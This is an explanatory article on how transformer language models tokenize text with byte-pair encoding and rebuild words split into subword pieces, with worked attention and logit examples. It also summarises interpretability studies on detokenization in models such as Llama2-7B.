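# How transformer language models complete words from subword pieces, and why they struggle with numbers

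## What does a language model work with when it completes a word?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The well-known ones, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer's input consists of subword tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. To finish a word, the model often has to combine several fragments already in the text and then choose the fragment that follows. This works very well for words but less reliably for numbers, which are split into similar pieces.

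### From text to tokens

A vocabulary of whole words is always too small. Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words and no entry for anything else. Single characters would cover every word, but they make the text many times longer, so the network has to carry information across greater distances. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) chose units between characters and whole words, which they built by applying byte-pair encoding, a compression technique from 1994, to words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the counting and joining.

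Their paper includes a toy text of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, each with an end-of-word mark. The pair e + s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so 6 + 3 = 9 times. Two other pairs also reach 9, and the code breaks the tie in favour of the one it met first. The first five merges are:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
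| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end mark | 9 | est (word-final) |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a new word into characters and then applies the merges in the order they were learned. "Lowest" never occurs in the toy text, but it becomes low + est. "Wider" stays as single letters because no merge applies. The merges are chosen only by frequency, so a token may not be a meaningful part of a word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might cut into un, h and appiness.

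The number of merges sets the size of the vocabulary. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets, the open-weight models of 2026 have vocabularies of about 65,000 to 262,000 tokens. Most current tokenizers start from bytes, whereas Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. The way these tokenizers treat digits affects how models do arithmetic.

Replaying the merges always splits a given text the same way, and researchers call the result the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary also allows others. "Table" with a space before it may be the single token _table, where the underscore stands for the space, but _ta + ble spells the same thing, as Busigin and Pinter (2026) point out in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. If every substring of "table" were in the vocabulary, the word could be split or not at each of the four gaps between its letters, which makes 2⁴ =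 16 tokenizations. Real vocabularies lack many of these substrings, but the number of tokenizations still grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?*. The whole set can be drawn as a diagram with a node at each position in the string and an arrow for each token, running from where the token starts to where it ends. Every path from the start of the string to its end is a valid tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses such a diagram to sample tokenizations at random.

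Researchers can therefore feed a model the same word whole and split, and compare what happens inside the model. The comparison is interesting because the model receives only an entry number for each token. The entry number for _table doesn't indicate that the word contains a b, or that _ta and ble combine to form it.

### One prediction from start to finish

When the text "her unh" is split into the tokens _her, _un and h, a good next token is appiness. The h alone is nearly useless for predicting it, so the prediction depends on moving information from _un to the position of h.

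The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of learned numbers per vocabulary entry. Each row is a token embedding. In Llama2-7B, a 2023 model that researchers often use for experiments, a row has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the token "h" gets the same row wherever it appears in any text.

The token embedding then becomes the starting value of a vector at that position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers (32 in Llama2-7B), each with two parts, attention and an MLP. Each part takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. So at any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

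Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. From the stream at each position, three learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position is compared with the key at each position up to and including the current one, and the better the match, the more of that position's value gets through. Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write

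$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their product has variance d, and with large scores softmax puts almost all the weight on one position and leaves training with very small gradients to learn from.

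Here is the calculation at the position of h, with invented numbers. The query of h is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d = 4 and √d = 2. To keep the sums short, we follow only two of the many numbers in the residual stream. These two start at (1, 0), and the values in the last column show what each token would add to them.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| _her | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
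| _un | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| h | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.58, 2.66). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (1.58, 2.66). Two thirds of the weight went to _un, and the second number at the position of h now contains some information about _un.

A real layer does this in many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices (the original transformer used eight heads per layer). Elhage and colleagues show that the usual way of combining the heads is equivalent to each head adding its result to the stream independently. They also distinguish between a head's queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, and its values, which determine what gets copied.

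The attention formula doesn't depend on word order, so some older models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embedding. Most newer models use rotary position embedding. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes how this method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens.

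After attention comes the MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each result (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation, in which each hidden unit detects a pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. Suppose the MLP in the example has a single hidden unit that sums the two numbers and subtracts 3. From (1.58, 2.66) it gets 1.24, which it adds to the second number, making (1.58, 3.90). Without the contribution from attention, the unit would have computed 1 − 3 = −2, which the non-linear function turns into zero, so it would have added nothing.

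At the end of the stack, another learned matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with unembedding vectors (0, 1) for appiness, (−1, 1) for urt and (1, 0) for ouse. Their logits are 3.90, 2.32 and 1.58, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.767, 0.158 and 0.075. The program then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

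Because everything enters the stream by addition, we can split a logit into contributions from each source. The 3.90 for appiness is the sum of 0 from the embedding of h, 2.66 from attention and 1.24 from the MLP. Real models also rescale the stream at several points, which makes this split a little more complicated. With the embedding alone, ouse would have been the most likely continuation, with a probability of 0.665. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Anything that depends on more than the current token has to come through attention.

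Current models keep this basic design with some changes. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent designs structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019, though many replace the single MLP with a set of smaller "experts" and run only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 per layer and uses nine. Some 2026 models also replace most of their attention layers with more efficient mechanisms. Kaplan and colleagues, and Busigin and Pinter, ran their main experiments on split words with Llama2-7B, which has neither change, so applying the details to the newest models takes some extrapolation.

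### What training rewards

All the matrices above start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them to make the model assign a high probability to real text, token by token. By the chain rule, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product:

$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(\text{token }k\mid\text{all tokens before }k)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the earlier ones, which the softmax at the end of the stack provides. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is appiness, the penalty in the example is 0.27. With the embedding alone, the probability of appiness would be 0.245 and the penalty would be 1.41. The attention head that fetches _un lowers the penalty, so training pushes the model towards developing it.

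This objective does not include words. A fragment in the middle of a word counts as much as the first token of a sentence. If the model forms something like a representation of the whole word "unhappiness", it does so because this lowers the penalty on later tokens. Later training on instructions and on tasks with rewards changes which continuations get high probabilities, but the model still produces them one token at a time.

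### Four ways to look inside

The numbers in a real residual stream are unlabeled. Researchers have several methods for working out what the numbers represent, and some methods support stronger conclusions than others.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To look for sentiment, they collect the vectors that a layer produces for positive and negative sentences, train the probe to tell the two apart, and test it on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a head in the example above stored whether "her" came earlier as a third number at the position of h, and every later matrix multiplied that number by zero. A probe could recover the number perfectly, but deleting it would change no prediction. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that a probe may learn the task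 by itself from its training data, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on randomised data. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal vectors and see how the output changes. When researchers subtracted a "sentiment direction" from the residual stream, the model's text turned to the opposite sentiment.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream of a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the example, it would give appiness a probability of 0.245 before attention, 0.647 after attention and 0.767 after the MLP, showing how the prediction develops. Kaplan and colleagues adapt the lens by comparing the vector with the token embeddings instead, to find which word the vector represents now rather than which token comes next. The lens relies on middle layers encoding things in the same way as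 the last one, and in some models it gives implausible results. It can also return only single tokens, so it cannot return a word like "unhappiness" that has no entry in the vocabulary.

Patchscopes get around that limit by using the model as the decoder. Researchers take an internal vector from one run, insert it into a different prompt, and let the model continue. Kaplan and colleagues used a prompt that begins "Repeat this word twice" and put the vector from the last piece of a split word where the word should be. If the model then writes out un, h, appiness, that one vector must have carried the identity of the whole word, since the new prompt contains no other trace of it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the word may be absent from the vector or present in a form that the early layers of the second run cannot use.

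Activation patching tests for causes by replacing one internal vector with the matching vector from another run and letting the rest of the calculation proceed as usual. Busigin and Pinter split "poor" into po + or and "error" into err + or, so that both words end in the same piece. They copied the output of an early attention layer at the second piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run, whose late-layer vector then came to resemble that of "poor". Since nothing else had been changed, the attention output caused the shift. This conclusion holds for the pair of inputs tested, but applying it more widely needs some care. Some studies replace a vector with zeros or noise, which can push the model into states that never arise in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for a change, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

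## How does it rebuild a word that has been split into pieces?

When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into un, h and appiness, the embedding matrix supplies a vector for each piece, but none represents the whole word. A few layers later, the vector at the position of appiness usually represents the whole word. Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into Libert and arian.

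The model rebuilds the word at its last piece because each position can only attend to itself and earlier positions, so no earlier piece of the word has access to all the others. At the position of "un", for example, the text could still continue as "unhealthy" or "unfair".

### The whole word appears at the last piece

If a model recombines pieces into words, a real word should leave a different vector at its last piece than a meaningless string does. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B reads as two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces. An ending like ing stayed an ending, so the nonwords had the usual kinds of pieces in the usual places. The probe gave each new vector the most common label among its four nearest neighbours in the training data. In the first layers it did little better than guessing. Its accuracy rose between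 layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. (The papers number layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.)

To check whether the probe had only picked up which pieces often occur side by side, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece, which also follows pieces it often occurs with but doesn't complete a word. The probe reached only 61% there. The control isn't perfect, since the last piece of a three-piece word has two earlier pieces as context and the middle piece has only one, but the drop is large. The probe's mistakes suggest that familiarity plays a role, since it classified the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "nonwith" as a word.

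Identifying a word is harder than telling it from a nonword. To test whether the model can do it, the same team took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, with the preceding 100 tokens of Wikipedia text as context. They applied their version of the logit lens to the last piece. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, this happened in at least one layer. Counting a match in any layer allows more lucky hits, but Llama2-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so luck can't explain much of the result.

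The process also tolerates some misspelling. The tokenizer splits "Develpoment" into de, vel, p and oment, which share little with the single token for "development". For typos like this one, the lens returned the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the time in at least one layer.

For words that have no token of their own, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to test whether the model could write out the full word from one layer's vector. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, and the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, the vector from at least one layer worked. For the other 22.6%, no layer's vector worked, but the model may still have rebuilt them.

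As the model forms a representation of the whole word, the word's pieces become harder to recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token, or one of its neighbours, from a single vector. At the last token of a split word, or of a name like "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. This drop, which Feucht and colleagues call token erasure, did not occur at other positions.

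"Erasure" is a little too strong, since Patchscopes can recover "un", "h" and "appiness" from a single vector at about the same depth. Both results make sense if the vector now represents the word as a unit, in a form from which later layers can recover the pieces but a linear probe for individual tokens can't.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score ψ for any sequence of n tokens:

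$$\psi=\frac{D_{\text{inside}}-D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

Both D terms are sums of drops, where a drop is how much a probe's probability for the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. Each token in the sequence supplies two drops, one for each of the two tokens before it, and the last token supplies one more for itself. Drops for tokens in the sequence go into the first sum, and all others go into the second. Suppose "patrolling" is split into pat + rolling. At rolling, the probability falls by 0.8 for rolling itself, 0.7 for pat and 0.1 for the token before pat. At pat, it falls by 0.1 and 0 for the two tokens before. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0)/5 = 0.26. A sequence that cuts a word in half scores lower, because the drop for the piece left outside is subtracted.

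Cutting 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring segments produced about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were split words or names. But the list contained fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles, and for Llama-3-8B only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were phrases like "gold medalists", perhaps because Llama-3-8B's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2-7B's and it splits fewer words. So erasure is a sign that a model groups tokens together, but it's a poor way to list the words the model has learned.

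### How attention finds the other pieces

To combine iens with _sap into "sapiens", an attention head has to give a high score to _sap. Kamoda and colleagues showed that one can find such preferences in the weights of GPT-2 without running the model at all. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is a token embedding e plus a position vector p. If W is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score between the current position i and an earlier position j contains four terms:

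$$(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{T}=e_iWe_j^{T}+p_iWp_j^{T}+e_iWp_j^{T}+p_iWe_j^{T}$$

The full formula also rescales the vectors and has two more terms that come from a constant in the query. But the first term above depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. With iens as the current token, head 7 scores _sap highest of all 50,257 tokens and Al (as in "Aliens") second. With _Jackson, the top three are _Peter, _Jesse and _Michael.

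To see which heads do this in general, they compared each head's scores for pairs of tokens with how often those pairs occur together in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, head 7 reached 0.88. Head 1 reached 0.40 because it gives its highest scores to copies of the current token. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, so the first layer as a whole tends to pick out earlier tokens that are close to the current one and likely to occur with it.

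This doesn't explain how a head treats single-token words differently, since they also have a token to their left but don't need rebuilding. Kaplan and colleagues measured this difference in Llama2-7B on 5,571 two-piece words. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece gave far more attention to the first piece than a single-token word gave to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the second piece gave less attention than the single-token word did. The model seems to gather the pieces early and then mostly stop attending to them.

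Attention weights show only which tokens a head attends to, though. To find out how the head's output affects the word, researchers have to change that output.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter did this with words that have a token of their own. They ran each word through the model twice, once whole and once split, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector of the whole word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors near the end of the stack:

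$$\text{canonicity}=\frac{h_{\text{split}}\cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}}\rVert}$$

The vectors come from layer 30 of 32 in Llama2-7B, because the last layer reshapes them for next-token prediction. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

Canonicity compares the model with itself, so it doesn't measure whether the model has the right meaning. A split word could end up with a different vector that works just as well, and it would still get a low score. In practice, canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched that of the whole word 78% of the time. In the lowest fifth it matched 24% of the time. These are some of the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits:

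| Word | Split | Canonicity | Top next token after the split | Top next token after the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | _sh + own | 0.96 | in | in |
| shown | _show + n | 0.29 | ights | in |
| cried | _c + ried | 0.92 | out | out |
| cried | _cr + ied | 0.29 | ie | out |
| gender | _g + ender | 0.98 | comma | comma |
| gender | _ge + nder | 0.36 | 8 | comma |

A linguist would prefer to split "shown" into `_show` + `n` rather than `_sh` + `own`, but the model does much worse with the linguist's split. It continues `n` with `ights`, as if the `n` had started the word "nights".

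To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of word pairs in which one split works and the other fails. In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last piece. For example, po + or has a canonicity of 0.91 for "poor", but err + or has only 0.48 for "error". Both words have the same embedding at the last position, so any difference must come from the first piece, through attention. Another 6,254 pairs share their first piece, such as fo + lder, which works (0.94), and fo + od, which fails (0.51). Attention can copy from the same first piece in both words, so the difference must come from what the model does with the last piece.

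They then patched single components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how similar the result was to the successful word. When the two splits shared a last piece, patching the Layer 1 attention output raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

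When the two runs shared a first piece, the same patch closed 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs were nearly identical (their average cosine similarity was 0.95). Patching the Layer 1 MLP instead closed 53%. So Layer 1 attention brings in information about the first piece, and the Layer 1 MLP combines it with the last piece.

Both patches also changed what the model predicted. After the attention patch, the top next token matched the one predicted after the whole successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. For successful splits, the match rate was 60.4%. As another control, Busigin and Pinter patched ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" into "a cat", where there is no word to rebuild. Layer 1 attention closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

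Most of the attention effect comes from three heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%, well above the sum of 24%. The runs differ in the values these heads copy from the first piece. Patching the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns changes almost nothing.

The vectors the heads write only slightly resemble the embedding of the whole word. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the similarity is weak but probably not due to chance. Busigin and Pinter describe the heads' output as a nudge that the MLP then uses to build the word.

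Layer 1 is surprisingly early, given that Kaplan and colleagues could read the word with Patchscopes only around layers 5 to 7, and with the lens mostly after layer 8. But the two teams measure different things. Patching shows when the last position has enough information for the word to come out right at the end, while the lens and Patchscopes can detect the word only when its form resembles an input embedding. Apparently the outcome is largely determined several layers before the word becomes readable.

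### Longer words and other models

A tokenizer can split "anticipation" into _ant + ic + ipa + tion and "participation" into _part + ic + ipa + tion. Only the first piece differs, so information about it has to move three positions to the right before the model can tell the words apart at the last piece. It can move there directly or through the positions of ic and ipa.

Busigin and Pinter tested this by taking a run where the word came out right and replacing the stream at a middle piece with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token there, so the replacement can only remove information that the position had collected from other pieces. In five-piece words, replacing the stream at a middle position had an effect during two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer deeper with each step to the right, as one would expect from a relay.

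The relays can partly substitute for one another. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, this was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately. But replacing them at only one layer at a time left most of the canonicity intact, so the last piece must get much of its information by other routes or at other layers.

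Longer words need more layers, but only a few more. Patching the whole residual stream at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words, and layer 6 for six-piece words. The distance between the differing piece and the last piece also matters. When the middle piece of a three-piece word differs, layer 3 is enough.

Attention and the MLP played the same roles in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at very different depths. The table shows the layer by which each model had closed 80% of the gap. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

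| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J-6B, Llama2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, three sizes of Pythia | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo-1.3B, two sizes each of GPT-2 and OPT | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

With only twelve models, some other difference could be responsible. The best comparison is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share a tokenizer, a training corpus and a type of MLP. Patching the stream after Layer 1 closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, and 4.0% in GPT-Neo, which uses learned ones. GPT-J is also larger, but size probably doesn't explain the difference, since patching closes only 15.7% of the gap in the even larger OPT-6.7B. Training two models that differ only in how they encode position would be a cleaner test.

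Busigin and Pinter suspect that a rotary head can identify the previous token in one step, while a model with learned absolute positions needs several layers to work out which tokens are adjacent. They haven't tested this. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2 favours nearby tokens from the first layer, so some information about position is available immediately, but it may be too imprecise to identify the exact neighbour.

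### Lookup or composition?

Kaplan and colleagues think that the MLP layers contain an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The gathered pieces would act as a key, and the MLP would return the matching word. Their evidence comes from applying the lens directly to what each MLP adds to the stream. In the typo experiment, some MLP output decoded to the correct word in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before the stream did.

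For words like eat + ing, they also set to zero only the MLP outputs in which they had found the whole word with the lens, about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. This result is partly circular, since they chose the outputs for resembling the word's embedding and then measured resemblance to that embedding. A second test avoids this problem by checking whether the model can name a country's capital when the country's name is split in two. It could do so 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after the targeted ones.

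Busigin and Pinter disagree with the idea of a discrete lookup and conclude that the Layer 1 MLP composes the word continuously. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal strength, and then declined, with no step or plateau.

A lookup could produce the same curve. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), the MLP retrieves a fixed vector (0, 1) for the word, and the whole word's vector points along (1, 1). With the retrieved vector scaled by α, the stream becomes (1, α), and its cosine with (1, 1) is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 2. The cosine also rises smoothly to a peak at normal strength and then falls. The experiment does rule out a switch in the later layers that responds to the word only once the signal is strong enough. To test for a lookup inside the MLP,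 one would have to change its input gradually, for example by blending the attention signals from po and err, and see whether the output jumps from one word to the other.

The two positions are also closer than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because a word's representation combines several vectors and the model may retrieve the word in more than one layer. A strict table of token sequences would have no entry for a misspelling like "develpoment". The model also can't reserve one neuron or one direction for each word. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that early layers represent many more token sequences than they have dimensions. Single neurons respond to many unrelated sequences, and only a combination of neurons identifies a compound like "social security".

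There is also evidence that models merge the pieces gradually. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes to look for parts of words as well as whole ones. Their model received the name "Layla" as L + ay + la. They could decode "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth layer. They saw this left-to-right merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

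If a model simply composed words from their parts, researchers might be able to do the same outside the model. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of each word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They used 2,745 words to learn the rotation that best aligned these sums with the vectors of the whole words. They then tested 687 other words, checking whether the whole-word vector nearest to each rotated sum was the right one.

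Adding worked better than multiplying or taking differences, but the models fell into three groups. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well in most layers. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon, the match was good at first but weakened in the later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate for the raw embeddings and then almost vanished. However, the Llama models reached high scores in their middle layers when both pieces were in the same input, where attention could connect them. Peng and colleagues take this as a possible sign of more memorisation. Most of the evidence on lookup and composition comes from Llama2-7B, so the balance between stored and composed words may differ in other model families.

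In all the models, sums also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot" or "prepared", than for root words like "limit". The pieces "li" and "mit" don't suggest the meaning of "limit", so the model must have learned that connection specifically for this word. Most plausibly, the weights store knowledge about individual words across many neurons and several layers, and the model draws on it gradually.

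### Whether the model depends on the rebuilt word

A vector could contain the whole word without the later layers using it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested this in an extreme case, with every character as its own token. They gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form and used a lens to check how many of the original tokens they could find in the vectors. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

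| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Original tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Next, they removed the recovered words by subtracting the part of each character's vector that pointed towards the original token containing that character. They did this from a chosen layer through the last layer. It lowered accuracy substantially when it started in the early layers, but had little effect when it started later. They also stopped the characters of a token from attending to one another. Doing this in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered tokens, and accuracy fell most when the blocking began early.

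So the models depend on the rebuilt words, mainly in the early layers. This may be why Llama-3.2-3B does so badly even though it recovers more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B. It recovers only about a quarter of them early on, and most of the rest in later layers, where removing them makes little difference. Qwen is harder to explain, since it loses almost no accuracy even though the lens finds only about half of the tokens. Either the lens misses many rebuilt words, or Qwen can partly do without them.

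Because rebuilding depends so much on the early layers, failures should also be detectable there. Busigin and Pinter took the average vector of the successful splits at layer 2 of Llama2-7B, subtracted that of the failed ones, and used the difference as a probe. A randomly chosen successful split scored higher on this probe than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time for words on their own, and 97% for words in sentences. They used only the best and worst fifth of splits, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. But a similar probe might detect a badly rebuilt word before the model has written anything.

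### Words without a token of their own

Measuring canonicity requires a single-token version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could only study words that a tokenizer would normally leave whole. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such version, and these are the words that models most often have to rebuild. It's still unclear whether these words go through the same two steps in Layer 1.

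Indirect evidence suggests that the result, at least, is similar. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector that forms at the last piece of a naturally split word, mapped it into the space of token embeddings, and added it to Llama2-7B's vocabulary as a new token. They trained two small adjustment matrices for the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before. When they instead built the new tokens by averaging the embeddings of the pieces, with the same training, accuracy was 47.3%. The difference was much larger on Arabic text, where accuracy was 53.2% with the rebuilt vectors and 21.1% with the averages. So the rebuilt vector contains a good deal of information that the separate pieces don't, and the model can use it like an ordinary token.

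Mehta and colleagues extended this method to fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model that has experts in place of a single MLP. Languages in non-Latin scripts have the most to gain, because tokenizers cut them into small pieces. Odia, for instance, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. New tokens made from the rebuilt vectors worked better than the averaged ones for most of these languages. They did poorly for languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, probably because it had seen too little text to learn the words.

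## How does it use the earlier text to choose the next piece?

Once a model has rebuilt the words so far, it still has to predict the next token. Suppose a story has mentioned a Mr Dursley, which the tokenizer splits into _D, urs and ley, and the text now reads "Mrs D". The token _D makes some continuations more likely than others, the _Mrs before it suggests a surname, and the earlier mention of Dursley makes urs almost certain to come next. These clues affect the logits through different paths in the model, and their effects are added together.

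### What usually follows the current token

The shortest path skips every layer. The embedding e of the current token stays in the residual stream to the end, so it adds eU to the logits, where U is the unembedding matrix. Like a model with no layers, this path can represent only how often each token follows the current one. Elhage and colleagues noticed that in models with layers, this path often represents token pairs that general grammar rules would not predict.

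The layers learn pair statistics too. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest part of a trained model that reproduces them. They froze the weights and trained a mask that either keeps a weight or sets it to zero, with a penalty for keeping too many. In eight models of up to a billion parameters, the match to pair statistics stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough to reach a correlation of 0.96 with real pair statistics, measured on how surprising each token was. The correlation for the full model was 0.63, because the full model also uses the rest of the text.

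Most of these weights were in the MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. When Chang and Bergen deleted them from the full model, it only repeated one frequent token. Deleting the same number of random weights had almost no effect. The deletion test matters because masking can yield a similar, though weaker, result even in an untrained model.

The first layer also turns the vector towards the next token. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer to the model's final vectors and measured how much rotation the maps required. In GPT-2 large, the median rotation fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees across the first layer, while the rotation needed to get back to the current token's embedding rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. Kaplan and colleagues could still find whole words in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, though, so the current word doesn't disappear.

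Pair statistics work well for fragments with few possible continuations. They're of little use after _D, which can begin hundreds of names.

### What other tokens add

Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with one attention layer and no MLPs combines statistics about which token follows which with "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after the current token B, however much text separates A and B. Some skip-trigrams complete split words. If "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is K, one skip-trigram raises the logit of nes, which continues "Knesset". Others handle words that the tokenizer splits inconsistently. "Ralph" may be a single token when a space precedes it, but R + alph at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. Some heads attend from R to an earlier _Ralph and raise the logit of alph.

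A single head can't represent every combination of three tokens, because it handles them in two separate steps:

$$\text{effect on }C=\text{attention}(B\to A)\times\text{copied}(A\to C)$$

Suppose a head has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Both "in" and "at" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head adds 2 to both logits after either preposition, so it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their small models. An MLP can in principle correct these errors, since it can respond to a specific combination of tokens once attention has gathered information about them at one position.

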